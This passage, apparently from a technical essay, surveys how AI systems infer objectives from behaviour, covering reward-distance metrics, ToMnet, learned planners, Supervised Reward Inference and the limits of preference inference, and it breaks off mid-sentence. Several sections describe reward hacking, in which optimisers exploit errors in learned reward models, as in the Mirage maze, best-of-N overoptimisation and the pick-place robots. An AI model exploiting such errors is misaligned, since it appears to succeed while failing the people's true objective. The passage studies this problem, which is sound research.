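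They also prove a bound on *regret*, the return an agent loses under the true objective by acting on the predicted one. For reward functions $R$ and $\hat R$ in a finite environment, regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. The number $K$ has to be large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret. The bound is very loose, however. With nine states, four actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can reach 324, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front of $\lVert R\rVert_2$ comes to 518,400. It could not certify a predictor with any realistic distance.

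Later researchers found other faults. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, a 2022 paper, objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where the function's values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues object to the term $\lVert R\rVert_2$, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. A loss of return that is small relative to $\lVert R\rVert_2$ may then be most of the difference between those policies.

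Their own family of distances, STARC, takes the environment into account. One member standardises a reward function with the help of a fixed default policy, for instance random movement. If $V(s)$ is the return that policy expects from state $s$, the standard version is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big]$$

For each of the two functions, the comparison first measures how much better or worse an action is than what the default policy would have done, which removes both shaping and redistribution. It then divides the result by its size to remove scale, and takes an ordinary distance between the two standardised functions.

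A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given environment, the worst-case regret lies between two positive constant multiples of the distance, where regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has no such lower bound. The proofs cover only finite environments with a single agent, so they don't apply to the rooms full of players that Aiyen had in mind.

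In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the STARC distance described above had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, a modest improvement over EPIC's 0.778. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although its actual distance is 0, and the true reward with its sign reversed had an estimated distance of 1.71. The estimates ranked the candidates sensibly but were too inaccurate to show that the copy's distance was 0.

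Designers could use either distance to test a predictor on simulated agents. They could also standardise the labels before training, so that squared error no longer penalises harmless differences. But standardised labels give every target agent the same weight, however strong its preferences, so designers who use them are assuming an answer to the question about apple-lovers and pear-lovers.

### Why low error can go with high regret

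Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, and the predictor is exactly right about 9,999 of them, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the remaining state, the true reward is −10 and the prediction is +10. The mean squared error is only $20^2/10{,}000=0.04$, but a planner using these predictions will go to that state if it can, because every other predicted reward is at most 1.

How much harm this does depends on how many states the planner considers, even though the predictor's error stays at 0.04. If the planner draws $N$ states at random and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, it picks the bad state about 0.1 per cent of the time with $N=10$, 9.5 per cent with $N=1{,}000$, and 63 per cent with $N=10{,}000$.

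In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models. Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ answers to a question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. As $N$ grew, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. They also proposed an alternative that penalises answers whose high scores have little support in the data, and proved that its performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows.

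Caution of this kind has a limit, which Huang and colleagues also derive. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original language model. Let $C$ be the *coverage coefficient*, which is large when a good policy relies on answers that the original model rarely gives. For any method of choosing answers, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the original model permits, there is a case in which the regret is at least

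$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the good policy always gives one answer that the original model produces once in 10,000 tries, $C$ is 10,000. With a mean squared error of 0.04, the regret can be 5 when rewards might range from 0 to 20. In this case the system misses an excellent answer rather than choosing a bad one. The reward model can be badly wrong about such rare answers because they contribute almost nothing to the average error.

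Gleave and colleagues designed a misleading reward function, Mirage, to test whether EPIC would detect it. In their maze, a simulated ball has to get around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near the spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. So even though EPIC was built to track regret, it missed this failure until the test data included the relevant part of the maze.

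*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, the conference paper that Lukas summarised, calls this an *error-regret mismatch* and works out when it can happen. If the data give every state and action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the threshold is strict. Ruling out an error of even 1 in a single state out of 10,000 requires a mean squared error below 0.0001. For any fixed level of error, there are also realistic data distributions that allow high regret. This can happen whenever some bad policy keeps to states and actions that make up a tiny share of the data. A reward model can assign the maximum reward to all of them, which makes the bad policy optimal under the prediction but barely changes the average error. The paper shows that similar problems persist when training penalises a policy for straying from its starting point, as RLHF usually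 does.

Later work has mostly tried to change how errors are weighted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes the mismatch to optimisation concentrating on the regions where the reward model overestimates most. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces ordinary regression error with a weighted error and derives regret guarantees from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to examples the current policy is likely to produce. This method significantly outperformed the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

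An accurate reward model can also be hard to learn from if its scores are too close together. For example, a model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but such small differences give a learner very little signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance slows learning, and that a more accurate reward model is therefore not necessarily a better teacher.

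Schwarzer and colleagues saw their system infer exploitable rewards when the labelled states did not cover everywhere a policy might go. They suggest collecting more labels in the states that trained policies actually visit. This is the most direct remedy for a predictor trained on simulated agents, and it is easy to do in simulation. But a system that acts on its prediction of a person's objective may reach states for which neither the training agents nor the person's past behaviour provides any evidence.

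## Networks trained on agents whose objectives are known

Researchers know the true reward $R$ in these losses because they choose it. They then build an agent that acts on it and record the agent's actions. In a simulator, they can repeat this process thousands of times.

Researchers can build the agent with *value iteration*, a planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours, then picks the action that leads to the best result. They can alter this calculation to make the agent plan badly in a particular way. They can also train a neural network on the reward by reinforcement learning, or script the behaviour, for example by having a robot arm point at its goal. The objective label is less certain for a trained network, which may have learned another goal, like the video-game agent that ignored the coin.

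### How the training population becomes a prior

A predictor that does well on such a population ends up approximating Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid B)\;\propto\;P(B\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The designers determine both factors on the right. $P(R)$ is how often they gave an agent the reward function $R$, and $P(B\mid R)$ depends on how they designed agents with that reward to behave. The network learns both from the examples, whether or not the designers thought about them.

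Take again the agent that wants an apple or a pear and walks towards the fruit it wants 90 per cent of the time. When half of all agents want apples, a step towards the apple makes it 90 per cent likely that this one does. If only one training agent in ten wants apples, the same step gives

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}=0.5$$

so the predictor would be undecided about a person who walked straight towards an apple. And if the designers had built agents that usually walk away from what they want, the predictor would take the same step as evidence that the person wants the pear.

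Rabinowitz and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with *ToMnet*, an observer network named after *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute desires and beliefs to others. They used their goalless agents, which choose among five moves (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. They drew each agent's probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way of generating random numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across the moves. At $\alpha=0.01$ one move gets nearly all of it, so the agent is almost deterministic, while at $\alpha=3$ the agent is erratic.

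If an agent has made the same move on all $n$ occasions so far, an ideal observer who knows $\alpha$ expects that move next time with probability $(\alpha+n)/(5\alpha+n)$:

| Kind of agent | No observations | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic ($\alpha=0.01$) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Erratic ($\alpha=3$) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on 1,000 agents of each kind. As expected, each network predicted its own kind of agent better than the others. The networks came close to the ideal observer, so one trained on nearly deterministic agents makes almost certain predictions after one observation, which is a serious mistake if the new agent is erratic. A network trained on a mixture of both kinds learned to account for both and adjusted its predictions to the agent it observed. Adding the missing kind to the training set fixes the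 problem, but only if the designers know it is missing.

### ToMnet

ToMnet has three parts. The *character net* converts each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to form the *character embedding*, which summarises how this agent differs from others. The *mental state net* combines the character embedding with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to summarise the agent's present state of mind. The *prediction net* uses both summaries and the current position to forecast the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. All three parts are trained together to make these forecasts accurate.

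The agents live in an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ends when the agent walks onto an object. For the experiment on goals, Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's rewards for the four objects from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.01$, so one object is usually worth nearly 1 and the rest almost nothing. The penalty is 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents plan by value iteration, so they act optimally. A typical agent will cross twenty squares to reach its most valuable object, because the trip reduces its total reward by only 0.2.

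Rabinowitz and colleagues then limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents. The agents separated by favourite object, even when the network's only training target was the next move. Nobody had given the network a preference as a label. It had learned to represent preferences because they are very useful for forecasting what these agents do. (To see which region of the plot stood for which object, the researchers still had to colour the points by each agent's true favourite.)

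Because of how the rewards were chosen, hardly any of these agents like two objects about equally, so the network has few examples for learning to recognise such an agent.

In a further experiment, 20 per cent of the agents had a higher movement penalty of 0.5 per step. Three steps lost them more reward than any object provided, so they generally took the nearest one. When the network had seen an agent take a long route to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere on the grid. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, it mostly predicted that the agent would again take whatever was close. This is sensible, because only the long route is strong evidence that an agent prefers a particular object.

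The hardest test used agents that were neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to reach a subgoal and then a preferred object. Some were blind and could only remember their own moves and rewards, some saw the 5-by-5 area around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was then tested on predicting 120 new ones. The agents in each set were less varied than 120 separately trained networks would have been, because Rabinowitz and colleagues used only 30 separately trained networks for each set and made four agents from each network by changing which object appeared as which in its input. They also kept only the best 20 of 33 training runs for each design, so few of the agents were incompetent.

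ToMnet's log loss for predicting the next move was 0.73 on the new agents, almost the same as the 0.72 on fresh behaviour from the training agents. A version with neither the character net nor the mental state net had a loss of 1.12 on the new agents. When Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the character embeddings, so that the prediction net received a summary of the wrong agent, the loss rose to 1.69. This was worse than using neither net, and also worse than guessing all five moves with equal probability, which would give 1.61.

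The agents could also be mistaken about their surroundings. Whenever an agent reached its subgoal, there was a 10 per cent chance that the four objects would swap places. An agent that could not see the swap headed back to where its favourite object had been, so an observer who saw the whole grid might wrongly conclude that it now preferred whatever was there. ToMnet saw the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that agents respond less to swaps they can't see, even when its training data contained no swaps. It did not learn exactly where an agent's field of view ends, and it overestimated the effect of distant changes.

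In a later experiment, ToMnet also learned to predict the agents' beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was and used these reports as labels. They acknowledged that this method would probably not scale as it stands, partly because it needs access to what others believe.

With these forecasts, a system can anticipate which object an agent will walk to next, even when that choice is a mistake. But to help the agent do better than it would alone, the system needs the agent's reward function, which ToMnet doesn't output.

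### Learning how an agent plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to recover reward functions from agents that plan badly. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she plans well would have to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it, whereas one who knows that people underestimate how long things take can infer that she wanted to finish on time.

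The method treats behaviour as the output of a *planner* $D$, which turns a world $w$ and a reward function $r$ into a policy $\pi=D(w,r)$. It first trains a neural network $f_\theta$ to imitate the planner on tasks where the reward is known:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i,r_i),\,\pi_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's policy is from the agent's. To infer an unknown reward, the method keeps the weights $\theta^*$ fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the reward until the network reproduces the agent's behaviour:

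$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(w,r),\,\pi\big)$$

Shah and colleagues tested this on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated six kinds of planner. One was optimal, and a *myopic* one looked only a few steps ahead. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The *naive* one stopped for a small reward on the way to a large one, while the *sophisticated* one anticipated doing so and took a long detour to avoid it. Moves sometimes sent the agent sideways. An *overconfident* planner underestimated this risk and walked too close to penalty squares, while an *underconfident* one overestimated it and kept too far away. Each kind also had a noisy version that usually chose better actions over worse ones.

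For each kind of agent, the network trained on 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the method then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each kind of agent.

| Method | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
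|---|---|---|---|
| Network planner trained on the agent's own behaviour, with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network planner trained to imitate an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network planner trained to imitate a noisy but otherwise optimal agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the network planners, the one that learned from the agent's own behaviour did best on average. For an optimal agent, however, the learned planner recovered 86.9 per cent of the available reward, while inference with an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent. The exact planner also did better on the other five noise-free agents, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

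The loss arises because the *value iteration network* only approximates value iteration, using ten rounds of updates and weights learned from data. The method then searches for the reward function that makes this imperfect planner reproduce the agent's behaviour, so errors in the planner become errors in the inferred reward. For instance, if the planner tends to undervalue distant rewards, the search can compensate by making a distant reward too large.

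Shah and colleagues' conclusion fits the noise-free agents better than the noisy ones. The exact planner recovered only 8.7 per cent of the reward for two of the noisy agents, and over all twelve kinds of agent it did much worse than the learned planner. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better, but they reported no such test. On these results, learning the planner was worth the approximation when the assumed behaviour model was badly wrong, but not when it was nearly right.

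They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. Starting from scratch, this recovered only 2.6 per cent of the available reward. Yet for optimal agents, the learned planner and rewards together correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of moves in new mazes, compared with 62.0 per cent for the method with known rewards. The planner and the rewards had adapted to each other, so they predicted behaviour well together, but the rewards were useless to a correct planner. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right objective.

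Joint learning worked much better when the planner had first learned to imitate an optimal agent, recovering 86.4 per cent of the reward. This was only about three percentage points less than the method that used 7,000 labelled policies. Most of the simulated agents were close to optimal, which favours this starting point. Both methods assume that an agent plans in the same way on every task. Shah and colleagues called this a strong assumption because people are likely to have different biases in different tasks.

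### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI), by Schwarzer and colleagues, trains one network to predict reward directly from behaviour, so there is no planner to invert afterwards.

The training data consist of many *tasks*, each with its own goal. Each task has a set of demonstrations, which record observations but not the agent's actions, and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. In the main experiments, the labelled states came from a simulated robot arm moving at random, so the states themselves contain no clue to the goal.

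A transformer, the type of network used in language models, turns each demonstration into a list of numbers. A second transformer, whose output does not depend on the order of the demonstrations, combines these lists into a *task embedding*. Smaller networks encode a state and combine it with the task embedding to predict a reward. Because the system computes the embedding only once for each task, it can predict rewards with little computation for the millions of states a robot visits in training.

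In each training step, the program picks 16 tasks and a random selection of demonstrations for each. It computes the task embeddings, predicts the reward of each task's labelled states and takes the average squared error. Gradient descent then adjusts all the networks together. After training, the system receives demonstrations of a new task without reward labels and predicts rewards for it. A robot then learns from those rewards through ordinary reinforcement learning.

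Schwarzer and colleagues used two tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. In *reach*, the arm moves its hand to a goal position. In *pick-place*, it grasps an object and carries it there. Except where they varied the amount of data, they used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels in all. They normally used 100 demonstrations per task, but only ten or one for some kinds of behaviour. Meta-World's usual description of a state leaves out some quantities that its reward depends on, such as where the object started, so Schwarzer and colleagues had to supply these to the network.

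### What the optimality theorem requires

The proof that SRI approaches the best return the observed behaviour allows rests on a stronger kind of accuracy than a low average error. As the number of training tasks grows, the largest error in any state, for any demonstrations that could occur, falls below any chosen $\delta$. If every reward is within $\delta$ of the posterior mean, the return of any policy is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. A policy chosen for the predicted rewards therefore loses at most

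$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy for the posterior mean. The factor of two is there because the chosen policy may look better than it is while the best one looks worse. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards off by at most 0.05, the loss is at most 1. Schwarzer and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between −3 and 3, so discounted returns could in principle range from −30 to 30.

Such a bound rules out high regret alongside low average error, because the prediction can't be badly wrong in any state. But the theorem relies on demanding assumptions. Besides a flexible enough network, a loss at its global minimum, full coverage of the states and new demonstrations like those in training, it requires bounded returns. The states, actions and network weights must come from *compact* sets, which among other things rules out values that grow without limit. The network's output also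 can't change too abruptly between similar inputs, whatever its weights. Otherwise, a narrow spike of error could survive between the labelled states.

The number of tasks has to grow without limit, but the number of labelled states per task can stay fixed. The theorem does not establish how many tasks are enough for a given accuracy.

### Gestures and wrong positions

In one experiment, the demonstrations for pick-place were only gestures, in which the hand moved towards the goal without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues measured success by *normalised goal proximity*, averaged over the whole episode. Proximity is 1 when the object is at the goal, 0 when it is as far away as at the start, and negative when it is farther. Even a perfect robot averages below 1, because moving the object takes time.

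Robots trained on SRI's inferred rewards scored 0.822 (standard error 0.051), compared with 0.903 for robots trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or slightly less. All three assume that demonstrations show the task done well, but a robot that copies a gesture doesn't move the object.

The comparison with imitation is uneven, because the imitation methods worked from one task at a time and had no access to the labelled tasks. The network learned what the gesture meant from those labels. In every training task, a hand moving towards a point went with a high reward for putting the object there. If the labels had instead penalised putting the object there, the network would have learned to treat the same gesture as a warning.

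SRI can also learn from behaviour that is consistently wrong. For one set of reach demonstrations, the arm went to a point

$$t=o+\alpha(g-o)$$

where $g$ is the goal's horizontal position, $o$ is a fixed centre and $\alpha$ now controls the distortion. At $\alpha=1$ the arm goes to the goal. At $\alpha=-1$ it goes to the mirror image of the goal, so a hand that stops 20 centimetres left of the centre indicates a goal 20 centimetres to the right. The mirrored demonstrations contain as much information as correct ones, and the network can learn to reverse them. At $\alpha=0$ every demonstration goes to the centre and no method could recover the goal's horizontal position. Schwarzer and colleagues found that robots learned nearly optimal behaviour when the distortion was reversible, and that random noise did more damage than consistent error.

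### The effect of less data

Schwarzer and colleagues tested how much data SRI needs by using ten demonstrations per task, in which the arm drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. Training on the true rewards gives a goal proximity of 0.96 for reach and 0.90 for pick-place.

| Training tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
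| 320 | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.50 |

The standard errors for pick-place are mostly between 0.05 and 0.09, so small differences between those scores may be due to chance. Still, pick-place clearly needs far more data than reach, and it fails almost completely with 80 tasks and 100 labels each.

More tasks seem to help more than additional labels for the same tasks. The network scores 0.86 on reach with 1,280 tasks and 100 labels each (128,000 labels in total), compared with 0.81 with 80 tasks and 10,000 labels each (800,000 in total). This supports Aiyen's emphasis on training with a great variety of agents, although the agents here differ only in the goal position for one robot arm.

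### Predicting a goal or an action instead

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried labels other than rewards. One variant predicts the coordinates of the goal and passes them to a ready-made expert controller. Another predicts the action an expert would take in each state. When the demonstrations were gestures, both variants scored 0.79, which is not clearly different from SRI's 0.82. On pick-place with circling demonstrations and only 80 training tasks, both did much better than SRI. Predicting the goal scored 0.76 and predicting actions scored between 0.70 and 0.75, while SRI scored between 0.02 and 0.50 depending on the number of labels.

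Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the predictions are used. A small error in a predicted goal position puts the object slightly out of place, but a reinforcement learner given a slightly wrong reward function may get more reward by exploiting the error than by doing the task.

However, the alternatives require more from the designers. Predicting a goal works only if a few numbers define the whole task, as a position does here. Predicting actions requires an expert who knows the best action in every labelled state, and the robot cannot do better than that expert. If the environment starts to respond differently to the robot's actions, the predicted actions become wrong, but the robot can be retrained on the same reward function. This ability to reuse the reward function is the reason for inferring an objective, although doing so carries a greater risk of exploitation.

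The pick-place task shows how the exploitation came about. Its reward function gives small amounts for approaching and grasping the object and a large bonus for success. The network lacked the capacity to fit both parts well. Fitting the bonus reduced the squared error more, so training favoured it at the expense of the smaller rewards. Robots trained on the result often failed to grasp the object at all. Schwarzer and colleagues corrected this by gradually raising the share of labelled states that showed an object being carried from 5 to 20 per cent. They could do so because they knew what the task required and could see the robots failing.

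Imitation methods can limit such errors, and those caused by gaps in the labelled states, by keeping the robot close to the demonstrations. This does not help when the demonstration is a gesture, because a robot that stays close to the gesture never touches the object.

### The learned planner's test, repeated

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of SRI on the grids from Shah and colleagues' study. The agents' complete policies are available for these grids, so the network received a policy instead of a set of demonstrations and output a map of rewards for the whole grid. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, used another 2,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 1,000 more.

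SRI scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of agent and matched or beat the learned planner on each. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better because it never has to approximate the agent's planning and then invert the approximation. If so, the disappointing 2019 result came from how the method used the known rewards, not from a lack of information in them.

### Conditions the three studies share

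All the target agents in these experiments were simulated, and the test agents closely resembled the training ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on 120 new deep-learning agents with the same designs and training as the 120 it had learned from. Shah and colleagues tested their planner on the same bias it had learned in training. SRI's demonstrators changed their goals between tasks but kept the same way of indicating them. When Rabinowitz and colleagues did test a network on an unfamiliar kind of agent, its predictions got worse, although those agents differed from the familiar ones only in how random they were.

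The researchers also knew the rewards because they had chosen them. Schwarzer and colleagues list training on estimated rewards, for example those inferred from people's stated preferences or facial expressions, as an important open problem. These labels would contain errors, and a predictor would learn the errors too.

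## What behaviour cannot reveal about an objective

A person's behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she goes about getting it. An observer sees only the combined result. Someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 is in a similar position, because the numbers could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Write $R$ for the person's reward function and $p$ for her planner, mistakes included. Her policy is then

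$$\pi=p(R)$$

and the observer has to work out $R$ from $\pi$ without knowing $p$.

### The smoker

A commenter on Aiyen's post described a smoker who wants to quit but finds it hard. Suppose an AI sees her buy cigarettes every week, smoke every day and complain about it. She may want to quit but keep failing because she is addicted. Or she may prefer smoking, all things considered, and complain about it the way people complain about jobs they would never leave. Her purchases and complaints would be the same in either case, but an AI trying to help her should offer nicotine patches if it believes the first explanation and leave her alone if it believes the second.

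More evidence of a person's behaviour helps an observer infer what they want only if the observer already has a view about how people act on their wishes. Suppose a smoker throws away a full packet of cigarettes on Sunday and buys another on Monday. Throwing the packet away is better evidence of what she wants if people show their real wishes in calmer moments, but buying another is better evidence if people make gestures they don't mean.

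The commenter predicted that the AI would conclude that the smoker wants to keep smoking while complaining about it, unless designers deliberately trained it on agents with unwanted addictions. Aiyen joked that a human psychologist might conclude the same thing, and suggested two approaches. One was *coherent extrapolated volition*, aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Aiyen expected this to be very difficult to implement, at least at first. The other was to accept that the smoker wants both to smoke, or at least to avoid withdrawal, and to avoid the harm. A powerful AI could then suppress her cravings or cure lung cancer, though Aiyen conceded that a less powerful one might just keep her smoking.

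The second approach works when the AI can satisfy both wishes. When it can't, it has to know how much each one matters to her, which it can't determine from her smoking alone.

People make such judgements easily. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed 50 people several episodes in which an agent chose where to eat, and asked whether it preferred a vegetarian cafe or a donut store. The agent had gone to the donut store more often, but most people inferred that it preferred the cafe, apparently because they took some of the donut visits as giving in to temptation. The researchers' computer model reached the same conclusion, which it could do only because they had included agents that give in to temptation among its hypotheses.

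### Three explanations of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone places no limit on what the reward function could be. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They give three explanations that fit every possible policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the smoker |
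|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |
| Follows her policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She has no preferences and just behaves this way |

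Reversing both the reward function and the planner turns the first explanation into the second, and any explanation can be reversed in the same way. If "she wants to be healthy and has trouble resisting cigarettes" fits her behaviour, so does "she wants to be ill and her planner is exactly reversed".

Some ambiguities about rewards are less serious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which behaviour is optimal, and observers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

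An earlier result also applies to an assistant that acts without knowing the reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the worst available mistake would lose 100 points, the assistant cannot rule out losing 50.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that the three explanations in the table are among the simplest available.

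Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million characters long. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any explanation into a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million characters. The explanation with no preferences consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward function and a reward of zero, so it might take a million and fifty. The other two also need only a few more characters than the policy.

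A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also separate her mistakes from her goals. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. These points suggest that the policy does not already contain the extra information, but Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture.

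The argument also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be written as a single character. But in any language where reversing a sign takes little code, a reward function and its negative are almost equally simple, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the smoker wants to be healthy or ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions already.

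Even a modest assumption about how an agent plans can help a great deal. Shah and colleagues failed to learn planners and rewards together from scratch, but their method worked well once they started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent. That assumption would suit the smoker less well than it suited their simulated agents.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study on learning from human preferences, made a related argument in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a researcher who has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this "easy" version unsolved, although it removes every practical obstacle.

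His argument depends on what the system is for. A system can match an expert while copying the expert's mistakes, but to do better than people it has to know which of their actions are mistakes. More accurate predictions of those actions don't provide this knowledge. For example, a table can correctly predict a chess player's blunder without identifying it as a blunder. An observer recognises it as one by assuming that the player is trying to win.

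In chess that assumption is usually safe. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a person wants to live.

### What a wrong behaviour model costs

Methods for inferring rewards get around this by assuming a behaviour model. The simplest is that the agent acts optimally. A more forgiving one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

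Here $Q(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it chooses actions with high $Q$. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal behaviour.

Interpreting an agent's behaviour with a wrong model can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want an apple or a pear, and walks towards the fruit it does *not* want 90 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores its behaviour has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats. One who knows how often the agent does this has an expected loss of 0.325. An observer who assumes that the agent walks towards the fruit it wants 90 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 2.08, because it confidently predicts the wrong fruit nine times out of ten.

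*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect with more realistic biases. Treating systematically biased agents as just noisy could give worse results than keeping the prior. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than those who assumed noise.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each behaviour model tolerates. If the observer only needs a reward function with the right optimal policy, the Boltzmann model works for any agent that might take any action but takes its best actions most often. If the observer needs the right ranking of all policies, the model tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error in either case.

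Suppose the smoker wants to quit. Her most frequent action, smoking, is the wrong one, which puts her outside even the more generous tolerance. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that she wants to smoke, and more data of the same kind would make it more certain.

### A small error in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models cannot guarantee the right optimal policy if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions change the environment. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm, though two years earlier they had suspected it would do little.

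The reason is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer considers a reward function that adds a potential of 1,000 for being in the garden. This pays her $0.91\times1{,}000=910$ for stepping into the garden and charges her 90 for each further step she stays. At the observer's discount factor, going in and staying forever is worth

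$$910-90\times\frac{0.91}{1-0.91}=0$$

so the extra term has no effect on the behaviour the observer expects, and no observation can count against it. At her own discount factor, the same plan is worth

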